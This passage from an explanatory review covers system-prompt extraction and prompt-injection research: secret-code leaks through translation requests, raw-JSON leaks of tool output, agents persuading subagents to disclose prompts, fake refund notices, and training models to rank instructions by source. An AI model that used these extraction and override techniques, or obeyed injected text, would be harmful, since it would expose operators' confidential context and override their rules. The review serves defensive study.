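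The project began with a simpler experiment on Claude Code, which can hand parts of a job to subagents with their own prompts. When the researchers asked the main agent to compare its prompt with the subagents' prompts, it disclosed its own. The subagents refused at first, so the researchers had the main agent persuade them. The five prompts totaled 6,973 tokens. Anyone can read these prompts by unpacking the Claude Code software, so the researchers could check their extractions against the originals.

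### When the true prompt is unknown

JustAsk's best-known result is a 100% success rate on 41 commercial models in January 2026. For most of them, nobody outside the provider could check the extracted text. Zheng and colleagues therefore measured whether a model's answers agreed with each other. They converted each answer into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, and compared two answers A and B by the angle between their lists:

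sim(A, B) = (e_A · e_B) / (|e_A| |e_B|)

They averaged the similarity between answers to the same technique and the similarity between answers to different techniques, and counted an average of 0.7 or more as a successful extraction. The 100% success rate depends heavily on that threshold. It would have been 90.2% at 0.75, 73.2% at 0.80, and 46.3% at 0.85.

Agreement between repeated extractions is reasonable evidence that a model isn't making up a new prompt each time, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time. Most current models have learned in training to describe themselves as helpful, honest and careful about harm, and would probably do so without a system prompt. Some of the 41 models may not have had much of one, since the researchers used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, rather than finished products with their own long prompts.

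Extracted text may not match the real system prompt, and the extractions Zheng and colleagues collected make this a serious worry. They classed 68% as weak because they contained little beyond the model's identity and generic principles. Only one, from Grok, reproduced the actual wording. Eleven models named the wrong developer at least some of the time, which the researchers attribute to training on other models' output. Training could also lead a model to produce plausible guidelines that aren't in its system prompt.

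The method did well where the researchers could check it. The Grok extraction had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt xAI had published, and one Claude Code extraction scored 0.94 against the text from the software. In the controlled tests, agreement between answers had a 0.94 correlation with accuracy. But all of these targets had a real prompt, so the checks can't rule out false positives among targets without one. The 41 successes are best read as consistent self-descriptions, an unknown number of which came from a hidden prompt.

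### How much does a secrecy instruction help?

Zheng and colleagues also tested defences on four models whose prompts they had written themselves. One version of the prompt had no secrecy instruction, another had a single sentence asking the model not to share its configuration, and the "attack-aware" version had about 2,500 characters listing JustAsk's techniques and explaining how to refuse. The table gives the similarity between the extracted text and the true prompt, so lower is better for the defender.

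| Model | No instruction | One sentence | Attack-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The single sentence cut the average by 6.0%, though Claude's score rose slightly. The attack-aware version cut it by 18.4%, but under unusually easy conditions, because the defender knew every technique the attacker would use.

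Two prompts for polite, careful assistants will score as fairly similar even if neither was copied from the other, so an 18.4% reduction in similarity doesn't mean that 18.4% less of the prompt leaked. The test prompts also came partly from the models' self-descriptions in the earlier experiment, so a model could score well by describing itself as usual. The ranking of the defences is probably more reliable than the size of the differences.

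In an earlier design that would have avoided this problem, the researchers planted API keys and other secrets in the prompts. They dropped the idea because the secrets "proved impractical to extract" and seemed rare in real prompts. Ten months after JustAsk's extractions, Serpa and colleagues reported very different results with a planted secret.

### Nevan and the random code

The Nevan project gave every model the same short system prompt, which contained a random code of 16 letters and digits and an instruction never to reveal it, including through translation, poetry or games. An attack counted as successful only if the exact code appeared in a reply. There are about 5 × 10²⁸ possible codes, so a model had almost no chance of producing the right one by making up a plausible prompt.

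The attacker was an AI agent powered by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and steered by a human researcher. It targeted all 363 distinct text models in OpenRouter's catalogue as of 6 October 2026. It got the code from 296 of them, or 82%. Another 50 did not reveal it, and 17 were unreachable. Four models released later also leaked the code, bringing the total to 300.

| What the agent asked the model to do | Models that first leaked this way |
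|---|---|
| Translate its instructions into French | 116 |
| Rewrite them in simpler English, keeping the code | 67 |
| Paraphrase them in another language | 22 |
| Fill in a form listing any codes in the chat | 21 |
| Adapt them for another country's market | 19 |
| Write its reasoning in a supposedly hidden comment | 18 |
| Other techniques | 33 |

In the first row, 116 models translated their instructions with the code left intact in response to a single message, even though the system prompt specifically prohibited translation.

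Of the 300 leaks, 170 involved a language other than English, and 119 of those were in French. The agent tried French first and removed each model from the queue once it leaked, so later techniques faced only the models that had already resisted. The counts in the table therefore don't show that French is especially effective, and they can't be used to rank the techniques. Asking for a word-for-word copy accounts for only three first leaks, but it might have worked on many of the models that had already translated their instructions.

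The models that didn't leak the code included most of the newest ones from the leading American labs, among them Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and every GPT-6 model in the catalogue. In the last stage, the agent held about 2,700 more conversations with models that hadn't yet leaked it and got just one new leak. The overall rate of 82% therefore reflects the range of models on sale, including small, old and specialised ones, more than the best available. But newer models weren't always safer. GPT-5 didn't leak the code, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model behind the attacking agent, also leaked it.

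One leak shows only that a model followed a user's request over its system prompt at least once. A model that leaks in one attempt out of a hundred counts the same as one that leaks every time. Serpa and colleagues also caution that a leak doesn't prove a model would reveal a password or produce harmful content. The code had no meaning, and a model might be less likely to reveal something labelled as a customer database key. That could help explain why Zheng and colleagues had so much trouble extracting API keys, although they also used different models and techniques.

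Not leaking the code doesn't prove that a model is safe either. Fable 5 didn't leak it, but outsiders had published the system prompt of the Fable 5 chat app in June. The app's prompt had much more text to extract and may not have guarded it as strictly. Nevan also counted only exact copies, so the count would have missed a partial or encoded leak. The experiment's prompt was only a few lines long, so the results provide no evidence on whether long prompts leak more.

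### Leaks from outside the system prompt

A system prompt can stay secret while the rest of the context leaks. The security company Quarkslab found this when it attacked a customer's support assistant before launch. In *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, El Yadini (2026) reports that the first 129 attempts all asked the assistant to disclose something about itself, and all failed. The team then asked ordinary support questions but requested the answers as raw JSON, and the second of these attempts worked.

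The assistant ran on LangChain, a framework that passes text between a model, its tools and a store of documents. When a customer asked about a claim, the model normally turned the results into a few sentences, but if the customer asked for raw JSON, it returned much of what it had received. In more than 200 attempts, the team never extracted the system prompt, but it did recover the tool calls with their arguments, the names of the internal agents, the output of a safety classifier and procedures written for support staff.

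The secrecy instruction didn't help because it covered only questions about the assistant, and the attack used a question about a claim. El Yadini concludes that only an output filter would reliably fix this. Quarkslab reproduced the attack on a mock health insurer with GPT-4.1 mini, but the customer's model is unknown, so the case doesn't establish how common the weakness is.

Secrets in a system prompt can also leak without the model repeating them. An application sends its system prompt with every request, often through several companies, and each can read all of it. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a test of this chain for the security company Dragos, in which Moore put fake secrets in about two million prompts. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the secrets included passwords, web addresses and keys to empty cloud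 accounts. Each secret went out in a single request to one provider, so any attempt to use it identified the request that had leaked.

The Chinese-language article *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) reports that at least three providers learned of break-ins only from the researchers. In one case, the intruders took every request the researchers sent during several short periods and tested some of the keys within hours. In the other two, the stolen requests included some marked for "zero data retention", a setting meant to stop a provider from routinely storing them. On a separate marketplace where the cheapest seller handles each request, sellers kept logs of customers' prompts and tried to log in to the researchers' test servers.

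OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company dropped three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 of its endpoints, some of them as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The model maker MiniMax said that its security software had extracted web addresses from requests and visited some of them, including addresses from zero-retention requests. MiniMax found no sign that prompts had otherwise reached third parties.

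Moore's test measured leaks of prompts in general, and the published accounts don't give a separate figure for system prompts. Still, someone who copies a whole request gets the exact system prompt and doesn't have to wonder whether the model made it up. Better training of the model can't prevent that. Dragos suggests that developers plant fake credentials in their prompts and treat any use of them as a break-in, which would at least reveal some leaks.

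### What an attacker gains

The harm from a leak depends mostly on what the prompt contains. A working password is the simplest case, because anyone who reads it can use it without further access to the model. Serpa and colleagues point out that the same string can be worthless or dangerous, depending on whether the prompt presents it as a meaningless code or as the key to patient records.

Tool descriptions are less valuable but can help someone plan an attack. A stranger who knows how the camping shop's assistant searches the inbox can write an email that it will find. Policy rules can also help an attacker. A customer who knows the refund limit could make several small false claims instead of one large one. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a model that answers sensitive questions in an educational context. An attacker who has read that exception can pretend to be a teacher.

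The harm from a leak also depends on who receives the text. A customer who extracts their own customer note learns little new, but leaking the same note to a stranger breaches the customer's privacy.

The security group OWASP includes *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* in its list of top risks for language-model applications, but treats the leak itself as a minor problem. It says a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and that the real fault is storing a password there or relying on the model to enforce permissions. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of the rules by using the application and watching how it responds. For example, the shop's customers could find the refund limit by asking for $90 and then $110.

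OWASP's own examples present leaks as more serious. In one, a bank chatbot's prompt mentions a $5,000 daily transaction limit, and OWASP warns that attackers who learn the limit can get around it. But they can do so only if nothing except the model enforces the limit, which is the underlying fault OWASP describes. In another, an attacker extracts a prompt that prohibits external links and running code, and writes an injection to bypass those rules. Here the leak does make the attack easier to design, though the rules were already weak.

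OWASP's 2026 replacement for the entry is called Hidden Context Exposure. That title fits the Quarkslab case better than the old one, because the tool results and internal procedures leaked from the context but the system prompt did not.

Zheng and colleagues take leaks more seriously. They call extraction the reconnaissance stage of a larger attack, because an attacker who learns a model's exceptions and tools can then write a jailbreak or an injection to match. This is plausible, but they tested only extraction, not whether attackers who had read a prompt succeeded more often. Competitors in Dziemian and colleagues' study could read the conversation before writing their attacks, but the success rates don't show how much that helped.

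Anthropic and xAI publish at least part of their prompts, so they evidently consider the risk acceptable for those parts. Their choice is limited evidence that leaks are harmless, because a company can leave sensitive parts out of the published version, as Anthropic does with its tool instructions, and a chatbot's rules on tone are less useful to an attacker than a shop's rules on refunds.

To measure directly how much a leak helps attackers, researchers could give two groups the same model, goal and number of attempts, show the system prompt to only one group, and compare their success rates. The difference would probably vary a lot between products. Knowing the exact wording of the refund rule might help a customer write a more convincing fake management notice, but it wouldn't help if the refund function itself rejected anything over $100.

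## Is a longer system prompt easier to attack?

A longer system prompt may be easier to attack because it has more text to leak, more rules for the model to miss and more places where an attacker's words might go unnoticed. But long prompts also tend to belong to more complicated products, so comparing the camping shop's prompt with Claude's 30,000 tokens wouldn't show the effect of length alone.

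A longer system prompt seems harder to extract in full but easier to extract in part. Several experiments show that defences against overrides weaken as the context grows, but in all of them the extra text was outside the system prompt.

### Five things that grow together

Suppose the camping shop's system prompt grows from 2,000 tokens to 30,000 over two years. The shop adds rules on warranties and gift cards, connects a supplier's stock checker, and lets the assistant cancel orders. If attacks then succeed more often, any of five changes could be the cause.

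| Variable | How it could help an attacker | How it could grow almost alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Each part of the prompt may have less influence | The shop pastes in a product catalogue |
| Rules | The model may miss some of them | The shop replaces a page of background with a page of rules |
| Authors | One of them may be malicious or compromised | A supplier takes over writing an existing tool description |
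| Powers | A successful attack can do more damage | The order tool can now cancel orders as well as look them up |
| Distance | A safeguard may have less effect on text far away from it | The shop moves the refund rule from the end of the prompt to the start |

Some of these factors are already fairly well understood. Adding harmless rules can make a model break a safeguard it used to follow. The chance that one of a prompt's authors is malicious depends on how many authors there are, not on how much they write. Giving an assistant more powers mostly changes how much damage an attack can do, rather than how likely it is to succeed. For example, an attacker can't make an assistant issue a $400 refund if it has no refund tool.

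Tokens and distance are harder to pin down. They are also closest to what people usually mean when they worry about long prompts.

### Whole copies and fragments

*Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured how well attacks extracted prompts of 16 to 1,024 tokens, mainly from two small models, Llama 2 7B and Phi-1.5B. Complete copies became rarer as the prompts got longer, but short fragments became easier to extract from Llama 2. When the prompts averaged 663 tokens, the attacks recovered 12 consecutive tokens nearly 100% of the time.

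Simple arithmetic could explain much of this. If a model copies each token correctly with probability c, and errors are independent, the chance of a perfect copy of L tokens is:

P(perfect copy) = cᴸ

If a model copies each token correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the others, it has a 98% chance of reproducing a 16-token prompt exactly and a 36% chance for a 1,024-token prompt. But the longer prompt contains 1,013 runs of 12 consecutive tokens, compared with five in the shorter one, and any of them counts as a leaked fragment.

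The formula doesn't extend well to very large prompts. It implies that a perfect copy of a 30,000-token prompt is practically impossible, yet outsiders have published what appear to be nearly complete copies of Claude prompts about that long. Copying errors aren't independent, and an attacker can ask for a long prompt in pieces.

The kind of text matters too. Liang and colleagues compared ordinary instructions with function descriptions in JSON, at similar lengths of 256 to 1,024 tokens. Attackers could almost never get a complete copy of the ordinary instructions, but they could get some of the function descriptions. This was surprising because the descriptions contained web addresses and generated keys that should have been hard to reproduce. It is a concern for products like Claude, whose large prompts are mostly about tools. However, the results varied a lot from prompt to prompt, and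 the length test used only six prompts in each of its six length ranges.

The results of a second study only partly support its conclusion about length. In *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Das, Amini and Wu (2025) tried three attacks on five models, using two collections of short prompts and one of longer prompts. They counted an extraction as successful if it scored at least 0.9 for similarity in meaning to the original prompt, where 1 is identical. The table gives the success rates for the attack that leads the model through the request in steps.

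| Model | Short prompts, multilingual set | Short prompts, ChatGPT roles | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 98.0% | 93.0% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 92.9% | 85.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.2% | 83.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 86.0% | 96.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.5% | 29.5% | 80.0% |

Das and colleagues conclude that short prompts are more vulnerable on the three smaller models. They base this on whether the reply matched the prompt exactly and whether it contained the whole prompt. Both of these strict measures are harder to meet with longer prompts, so the conclusion fits the finding about complete copies. When leaks were measured by similarity, Gemma 2 leaked the long prompts slightly more often than either short set, and GPT-4.1 leaked them much more often. GPT-4 leaked them least. These patterns held for all three attacks.

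The three collections also differ in more than length. On GPT-4.1, the two short sets were 38 points apart in the table, so a prompt's content or style can matter as much as its length.

How well the defences worked depended more on the model than on the prompt. Adding an instruction not to reveal the prompt stopped every attack on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, including those on the long prompts, but Gemma 2 still leaked 65% to 75% of its prompts. In each table row, the paper reports the same figure for all three attacks under this defence, so the figure may come from one measurement rather than three. Putting safety instructions both before and after the prompt kept leaks to 1% or less on the GPT models, but Gemma 2 still leaked up to 68%.

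The third defence was a filter outside the model that blocked any reply containing the prompt or a long enough piece of it. It kept the success rate of most attacks on the smaller models below 5%, though one attack reached 32%. The filter looks for matching text, so a translated copy of the prompt could get past it.

This study used fixed attacks, so even their complete failure is weak evidence about an attacker who adapts. A short prompt doesn't offer much protection either. The one in the Nevan project was only a few lines long, and most models leaked its secret code. For the camping shop, the result on fragments probably matters most, because a customer who wants to know the refund limit needs only one line of the prompt.

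### Long documents and weaker defences

The clearest evidence that length affects overrides comes from tests on long documents. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) had models review research papers, screen CVs, review code and summarise emails. The inputs ranged from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, and each contained an injection, such as a fake message from conference organisers demanding a high score for the paper.

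Meta SecAlign 8B, one of the defences tested, is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to resist injection. Attacks on it succeeded at most 1% of the time on three older benchmarks with short inputs, but 78% of the time on the long documents.

The older benchmarks also had different tasks, so Liu and colleagues ran a controlled test on paper reviews. They kept the paper, system prompt, attack and model fixed and varied how much of the paper the model received. The only other change was a small edit to the task instruction, to ask for a judgment based on the supplied sections. PromptLocate, in the table, is a defence that tries to find and remove the injected passage.

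| Text supplied | No defence | Warning in the prompt | PromptLocate | Meta SecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 93% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 90% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 98% | 45% | 78% |

Attacks on the undefended model nearly always worked, so extra text could hardly make them more successful. But the defences that worked on short text became less effective as the text got longer.

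The last row is questionable because all of its figures, including those for three defences left out here, match the averages across all four tasks given elsewhere in the paper. For paper reviews alone, the main results are 56% for PromptLocate and 100% for SecAlign. If those are the right figures, the effect of length is even larger than the table suggests.

This experiment lengthened the untrusted document but kept the system prompt the same. The result therefore shows the risk of a customer sending the camping shop a very long email, but not what would happen if the shop wrote a very long policy. It also comes from an 8-billion-parameter model. On GPT-5.6, the same kind of attack succeeded 61% of the time, averaged over the four tasks, compared with 8% when there was no injection. So a much stronger model is also vulnerable on long documents, but without a matching test on short ones,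 we can't tell how much of that is due to length.

Detectors also had trouble with long text. Liu and colleagues split the documents into segments and ran each detector on one segment at a time. Most detectors missed more attacks when the segments were larger and raised more false alarms when they were smaller.

Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, compared short and long text on three models. They took 694 questions, each with a short passage containing the answer, and had GPT-5.4-mini expand the passages to an average of 4,032 words. Each table cell gives the average success rate of five types of attack, first with the short passage and then with the long one.

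| Defence | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% → 87% | 70% → 76% | 76% → 73% |
| Reminder placed first, not to follow instructions in the data | 90% → 85% | 43% → 81% | 71% → 71% |
| Warning about malicious content | 86% → 87% | 51% → 80% | 65% → 59% |
| User's question repeated after the passage | 62% → 52% | 29% → 25% | 33% → 28% |

With no defence, length again made little difference. On Llama 3.1 70B, the reminder and the warning lost most of their effect in long text. Phan and colleagues conclude that longer contexts dilute such instructions, but the loss occurred on only one of the three models. On Qwen3 30B, the reminder barely helped at either length, and the warning worked slightly better on long passages.

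Repeating the question after the passage worked a little better on long text with all three models. The repeated question comes right before the model's reply, however long the passage is. This suggests that the position of a safeguard may matter more than the total length of the text.

Position doesn't explain everything, though. The researchers also designed an attack with two injections at opposite ends of the text, both disguised to match its topic. Even with the question repeated, the attack's success rate against Llama 3.1 70B rose from 16% to 40% when the passages were long.

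### How far away is the safeguard?

The effect of distance between the system prompt and an attack is easier to study if the text between them has nothing to do with the task. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B with a safety system prompt at the start of the context, a jailbreak at the end, and up to 65,536 tokens of the 1908 book *The Horse in History* in between.

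Without the book as padding, the model resisted about 44% of the jailbreaks with no system prompt, about 65% with a short safety prompt, and about 87% with a summary of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. Both prompts became less effective as the researchers added pages of the book. Eventually, the model resisted fewer jailbreaks with a safety prompt than with the same padding alone.

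That last result is odd, because if the safety prompt had simply stopped having an effect, the model's resistance should have fallen to the unprompted level and stayed there. The padding also affected the unprompted model, which resisted 52.5% of the jailbreaks with 8,192 tokens of padding but only 35.9% with 65,536. A fair test of a long prompt therefore has to compare it with an equally long context that lacks the safeguard.

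Lowet and Kurzeja suspected that the model attends less to the system prompt as the jailbreak gets further away from it. They tested this with defences that adjust the model's internal calculations at every token, so that their distance from the jailbreak is always zero. These stayed effective at every length. This supports the explanation, but the test used one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and two jailbreak templates. They left out their other three types of jailbreak because padding alone changed the success of those too much. Most of Qwen3.5-4B's layers also use linear attention, which needs less computation to handle earlier text, so distance might matter less in other models.

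*LongPIBench* gives some further evidence on position. In code reviews, injections succeeded 53% of the time on the first line, 85% in the middle and 87% on the last line. An injection at the end of a document is further from the instructions that come before the document, but closer to the reply. The experiment can't show which of the two matters.

These results give the camping shop a reason to care where its refund rule is. At the start of a 30,000-token prompt, the rule is separated from the customer's email by nearly all of that text, while at the end it is about as close to the email as it would be in a short prompt. Moving the rule to the end could therefore remove much of the added distance without shortening the prompt, but the shop would still have to test whether the model then followed the rule more reliably.

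### The dilution argument

People often explain these results by saying that long contexts dilute instructions. Applied to the system prompt, the argument can point either way. Suppose the shop's system prompt has S tokens and everything else in the context has U tokens. The system prompt's share of the context is:

S / (S + U)

With 6,000 tokens of conversation and email, a 2,000-token system prompt makes up 25% of the context, while a 30,000-token prompt makes up 83%. If a larger share gave trusted text more influence, a longer system prompt would be harder to override. In *LongPIBench* and *MINE*, the untrusted text grew instead, so the trusted share fell.

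As a system prompt gets longer, any single rule and the attacker's text both shrink as a share of the context, by the same factor. If a 40-token refund rule falls from 0.5% of the context to about 0.1%, an 80-token fake management notice falls from 1% to about 0.2%, which is still twice the rule's share.

A similar point applies inside the model. In a standard attention layer, each earlier token i has a relevance score zᵢ, and its weight in computing the next step is:

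wᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding tokens makes the sum larger and so reduces the weight of every token that was already there. But for a token in the refund rule and a token in the fake notice, the ratio of the weights is:

w_rule / w_notice = exp(z_rule − z_notice)

This ratio doesn't include the rest of the prompt, so if the scores stayed the same, adding 28,000 tokens wouldn't change the rule's strength relative to the notice.

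In practice the scores change, because they depend on the positions of the tokens and on what earlier layers have computed from the surrounding text. A long prompt could therefore still weaken the rule by moving it further away, by adding similar rules that compete with it, or by making the notice look more like ordinary policy. These explanations are more specific than dilution, and researchers could test each one separately.

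### When more text helps

Some additions to a system prompt clearly make a model safer. In *INFUSE*, for example, instructions to resist injections worked better than any other defence.

Longer prompts can also reduce failures that involve no attacker. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for odd habits that models picked up from their training data. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, answered "no" when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, then gave 13 as the correct answer. The researchers repeated their search with Anthropic's published system prompts, which describe in detail how Claude should behave. They found far fewer of these failures, and the remaining ones were harder to reproduce.

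Claude's system prompts may have helped partly by adding text, regardless of its content, and not only through their detailed guidance. Murray and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model from Ai2 that had learned to deny true statements about who invented what. It did this less often when almost any earlier exchanges came before the question, including exchanges in which the assistant contradicted the user. Either way, this is evidence against the idea that every extra token makes a model less reliable.

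A prompt's wording can also have a much larger effect than any of the length effects above. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models as email assistants, each with 10 system prompts. The assistants had to decide whether to open the links in 2,000 emails, half of which were phishing. GPT-4o mini let through under 1% of the phishing emails when its prompt put security first, and 97% when its prompt emphasised efficiency.

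A prompt that made the model block every email would also let through under 1%, so the low figure doesn't necessarily mean the assistant is good. After penalising configurations for false alarms, Litvak considered only 4 of the 110 combinations attractive for real use. The emails were written to fool people and contained no instructions aimed at a model, so the study measures how a system prompt affects the model's judgement, not whether an attacker can override the prompt.

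Litvak's study does suggest one way that adding rules could help an attacker. Some of the prompts told the model to check whether the sender's address and the link used the same domain. This worked well on ordinary phishing, where the best configuration caught 93.7% of phishing emails and wrongly blocked 3.8% of legitimate ones. But attackers can register a domain and use it for both the address and the link. Against such emails, the prompts lost up to half of their ability to detect phishing. Litvak examined detailed replies in which the model had let a phishing email through, and in 98% of them the model's reasoning was consistent with the rule.

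Narrow rules like this also made some models worse at catching phishing in general. Models that had done well with broad safety instructions lost up to 19 percentage points, apparently because they relied only on the signal in the rule. The shop could make the same mistake by adding a rule that any management notice with a valid order number is genuine. The customer already knows the order number, so the fake notice would pass.

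### Testing length on its own

None of these studies tests attacks on a model while varying only the length of its system prompt. The camping shop's refund limit would make a good test case because software can check the log for any refund over $100, without needing a language model to judge the result.

If the system prompt gets longer and the refund rule stays the same, the rule ends up further from the start of the prompt, the end, or both. The experiment therefore needs at least two long versions, one with text added before the rule and one with text added after it. A third version can separate the effect of extra rules from that of extra text.

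| Version | Total tokens | Rules | Tokens before the refund rule | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2,000 | 12 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Filler before the rule | 30,000 | 12 | 29,000 | 1,000 |
| Filler after the rule | 30,000 | 12 | 1,000 | 29,000 |
| Extra rules before the rule | 30,000 | 300 | 29,000 | 1,000 |

The filler could be product descriptions that contain no instructions. The shop's own staff would write all of it, and the assistant would have the same six tools in every version. The customer's email would also stay the same length, with the fake notice in the same place.

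If attacks succeeded more often with both kinds of filler than with the short prompt, length would be the most likely cause. If they succeeded more often only with the filler after the rule, distance would be the better explanation. If they succeeded more often with extra rules than with filler in the same position, that would suggest the number of rules matters.

The researchers would also need to run each version without attacks, with honest customers asking for $400. Otherwise, they might mistake a model that had missed the rule for one that an attacker had fooled. They should also check ordinary refunds under $100, because an assistant that refuses every refund would look secure.

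To test the dilution argument, the researchers could add a version in which the rest of the context grows in proportion to the system prompt. If the rest started at 6,000 tokens, it would have to reach 90,000 to keep the system prompt's share at 25%. If attacks worked better in this version than with the long prompt and the original email, the amount of untrusted text would matter more than the length of the system prompt.

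The experiment would need a lot of attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a 5% attack success rate from an 8% rate would take about 1,060 attempts per version. For a model that is already hard to attack, distinguishing 0.5% from 1% would take about 4,700. The formula assumes independent attempts, so the researchers would need many different fake notices rather than repeats of a few.

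Fixed notices would be enough for a first round. After that, attackers should get the same number of attempts against each version and be able to adapt their notices, since one written for a short prompt may not work best on a long one. The researchers would also have to repeat the whole experiment on several models. In *MINE*, testing only Llama 3.1 70B would have suggested that long text ruins a warning, while testing only Qwen3 30B would have suggested that it doesn't.

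## Can models be trained to rank instructions by source?

Models learn whose instructions to obey from training examples, so better training can make the camping shop's refund rule harder to override. The best models now resist nearly all the injections in their developers' own tests. But researchers have adapted their attacks to break several published defences that once looked almost perfect.

### Teaching a model whom to obey

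OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Eric Wallace and colleagues, traced many attacks to models giving the system prompt the same priority as text from users and third parties. Willison points out that the OpenAI team thought training models to ignore every instruction in lower-ranked text would go too far, because many of those instructions are harmless. For example, a shop's assistant should reply in Spanish if a customer asks it to.

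The team therefore trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. In the first kind, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts placed at different ranks, and the model had to satisfy every part. In the second, a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one, and the model had to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, updated this method at OpenAI. They define the ranking as a way of narrowing down the acceptable replies. Let B₀ be all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting down from system to developer, user and tool. Then:

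Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The shop's refund limit first rules out every reply that refunds more than $100. Suppose a customer asks in one message for a $400 refund and an answer in Spanish. The request for $400 has no effect because none of the remaining replies grants it, but some of them are in Spanish, so the model should still answer in Spanish. In practice, the model therefore has to apply the rule to each instruction separately.

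The training has four parts:

1. A language model writes a simple task. It consists of a high-ranked instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, a gap for a lower-ranked message, and a short Python program that checks whether a reply obeys the instruction.
2. An attacker model fills the gap. It tries a message on the model in training, sees whether the attack worked and revises the message, up to a fixed number of tries.
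3. The model in training answers the final message several times. The program scores each answer, and reinforcement learning makes the successful ones more likely.
4. Other tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. In one, the model has a password that its instructions describe as not confidential.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust* notes that the 2024 version had three ranks and used language models as judges. A model can learn to fool such a judge much more easily than a Python check. Guo and colleagues kept the tasks easy so that a failure would reflect poor ranking rather than a lack of ability.

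The fourth part keeps the model from learning a common shortcut, refusing anything suspicious. When the researchers left it out, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score on tests for unnecessary refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness in safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

The full training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests, some of them very different from the training tasks. But the model's answers beat those of OpenAI's older o1 model only 66% of the time, down from 71%, and its score for user preference also fell. It got no better at handling conflicts between system and developer messages.

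Mu and colleagues had used more realistic examples. They collected 1,850 system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's chat service, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet list the rules in each one and write user messages that were consistent with those rules or conflicted with them. In one example, the assistant plays a duck that may only quack and describe its movements, and a conflicting user message tells it to speak English. These prompts are more like the shop's prompt than a task about a PIN is, but a simple program can't judge whether a reply stays in character.

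### A worked training pair

Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, distinguish goals, such as summarising a paper, from constraints, such as using exactly three bullet points. Every instruction conflict in training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA involved at least one constraint, so the researchers generated 9,544 examples of conflicts between two goals.

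In one example, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside XML tags. The user's message tells the model to swap the case of every letter in the system message. The preferred reply is the user's sentence, unchanged, inside the tags. The rejected reply is the system message with its case swapped, starting "eNCODE THE USER MESSAGE". A program can carry out either instruction exactly, so the correct reply is unambiguous.

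Chen and colleagues trained two small models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. For a context x, a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, this method minimises:

L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here π is the probability the model being trained gives a reply, π₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β, 0.1 in this experiment, controls how closely the trained model stays to the original model. At the start of training, π and π₀ are equal, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.626.

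SecAlign, a 2024 defence that Sizhe Chen also worked on, applies the same objective to injections in documents. The preferred reply follows the real instruction, and the rejected reply follows the injected one. In a pair for the camping shop, x would include the refund rule and the email with the fake notice. The preferred reply would hand the case to a human, and the rejected one would issue a $400 refund.

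Training on the odd text-processing pairs also helped with realistic conflicts. The ratio of a model's performance under conflict to its performance without one rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it. For example, the original Qwen model tried to run an installation command it found in a software project's documentation. After training, it summarised the project and asked before running anything.

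Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learns to treat the higher-ranked message as a function and the lower-ranked one as its input. On some tests the ratio exceeded 100%, meaning the models did better with a conflict than without one. This is a sign of over-defence. The researchers didn't test attacks designed to beat the trained models.

### Making the source easier to recognise

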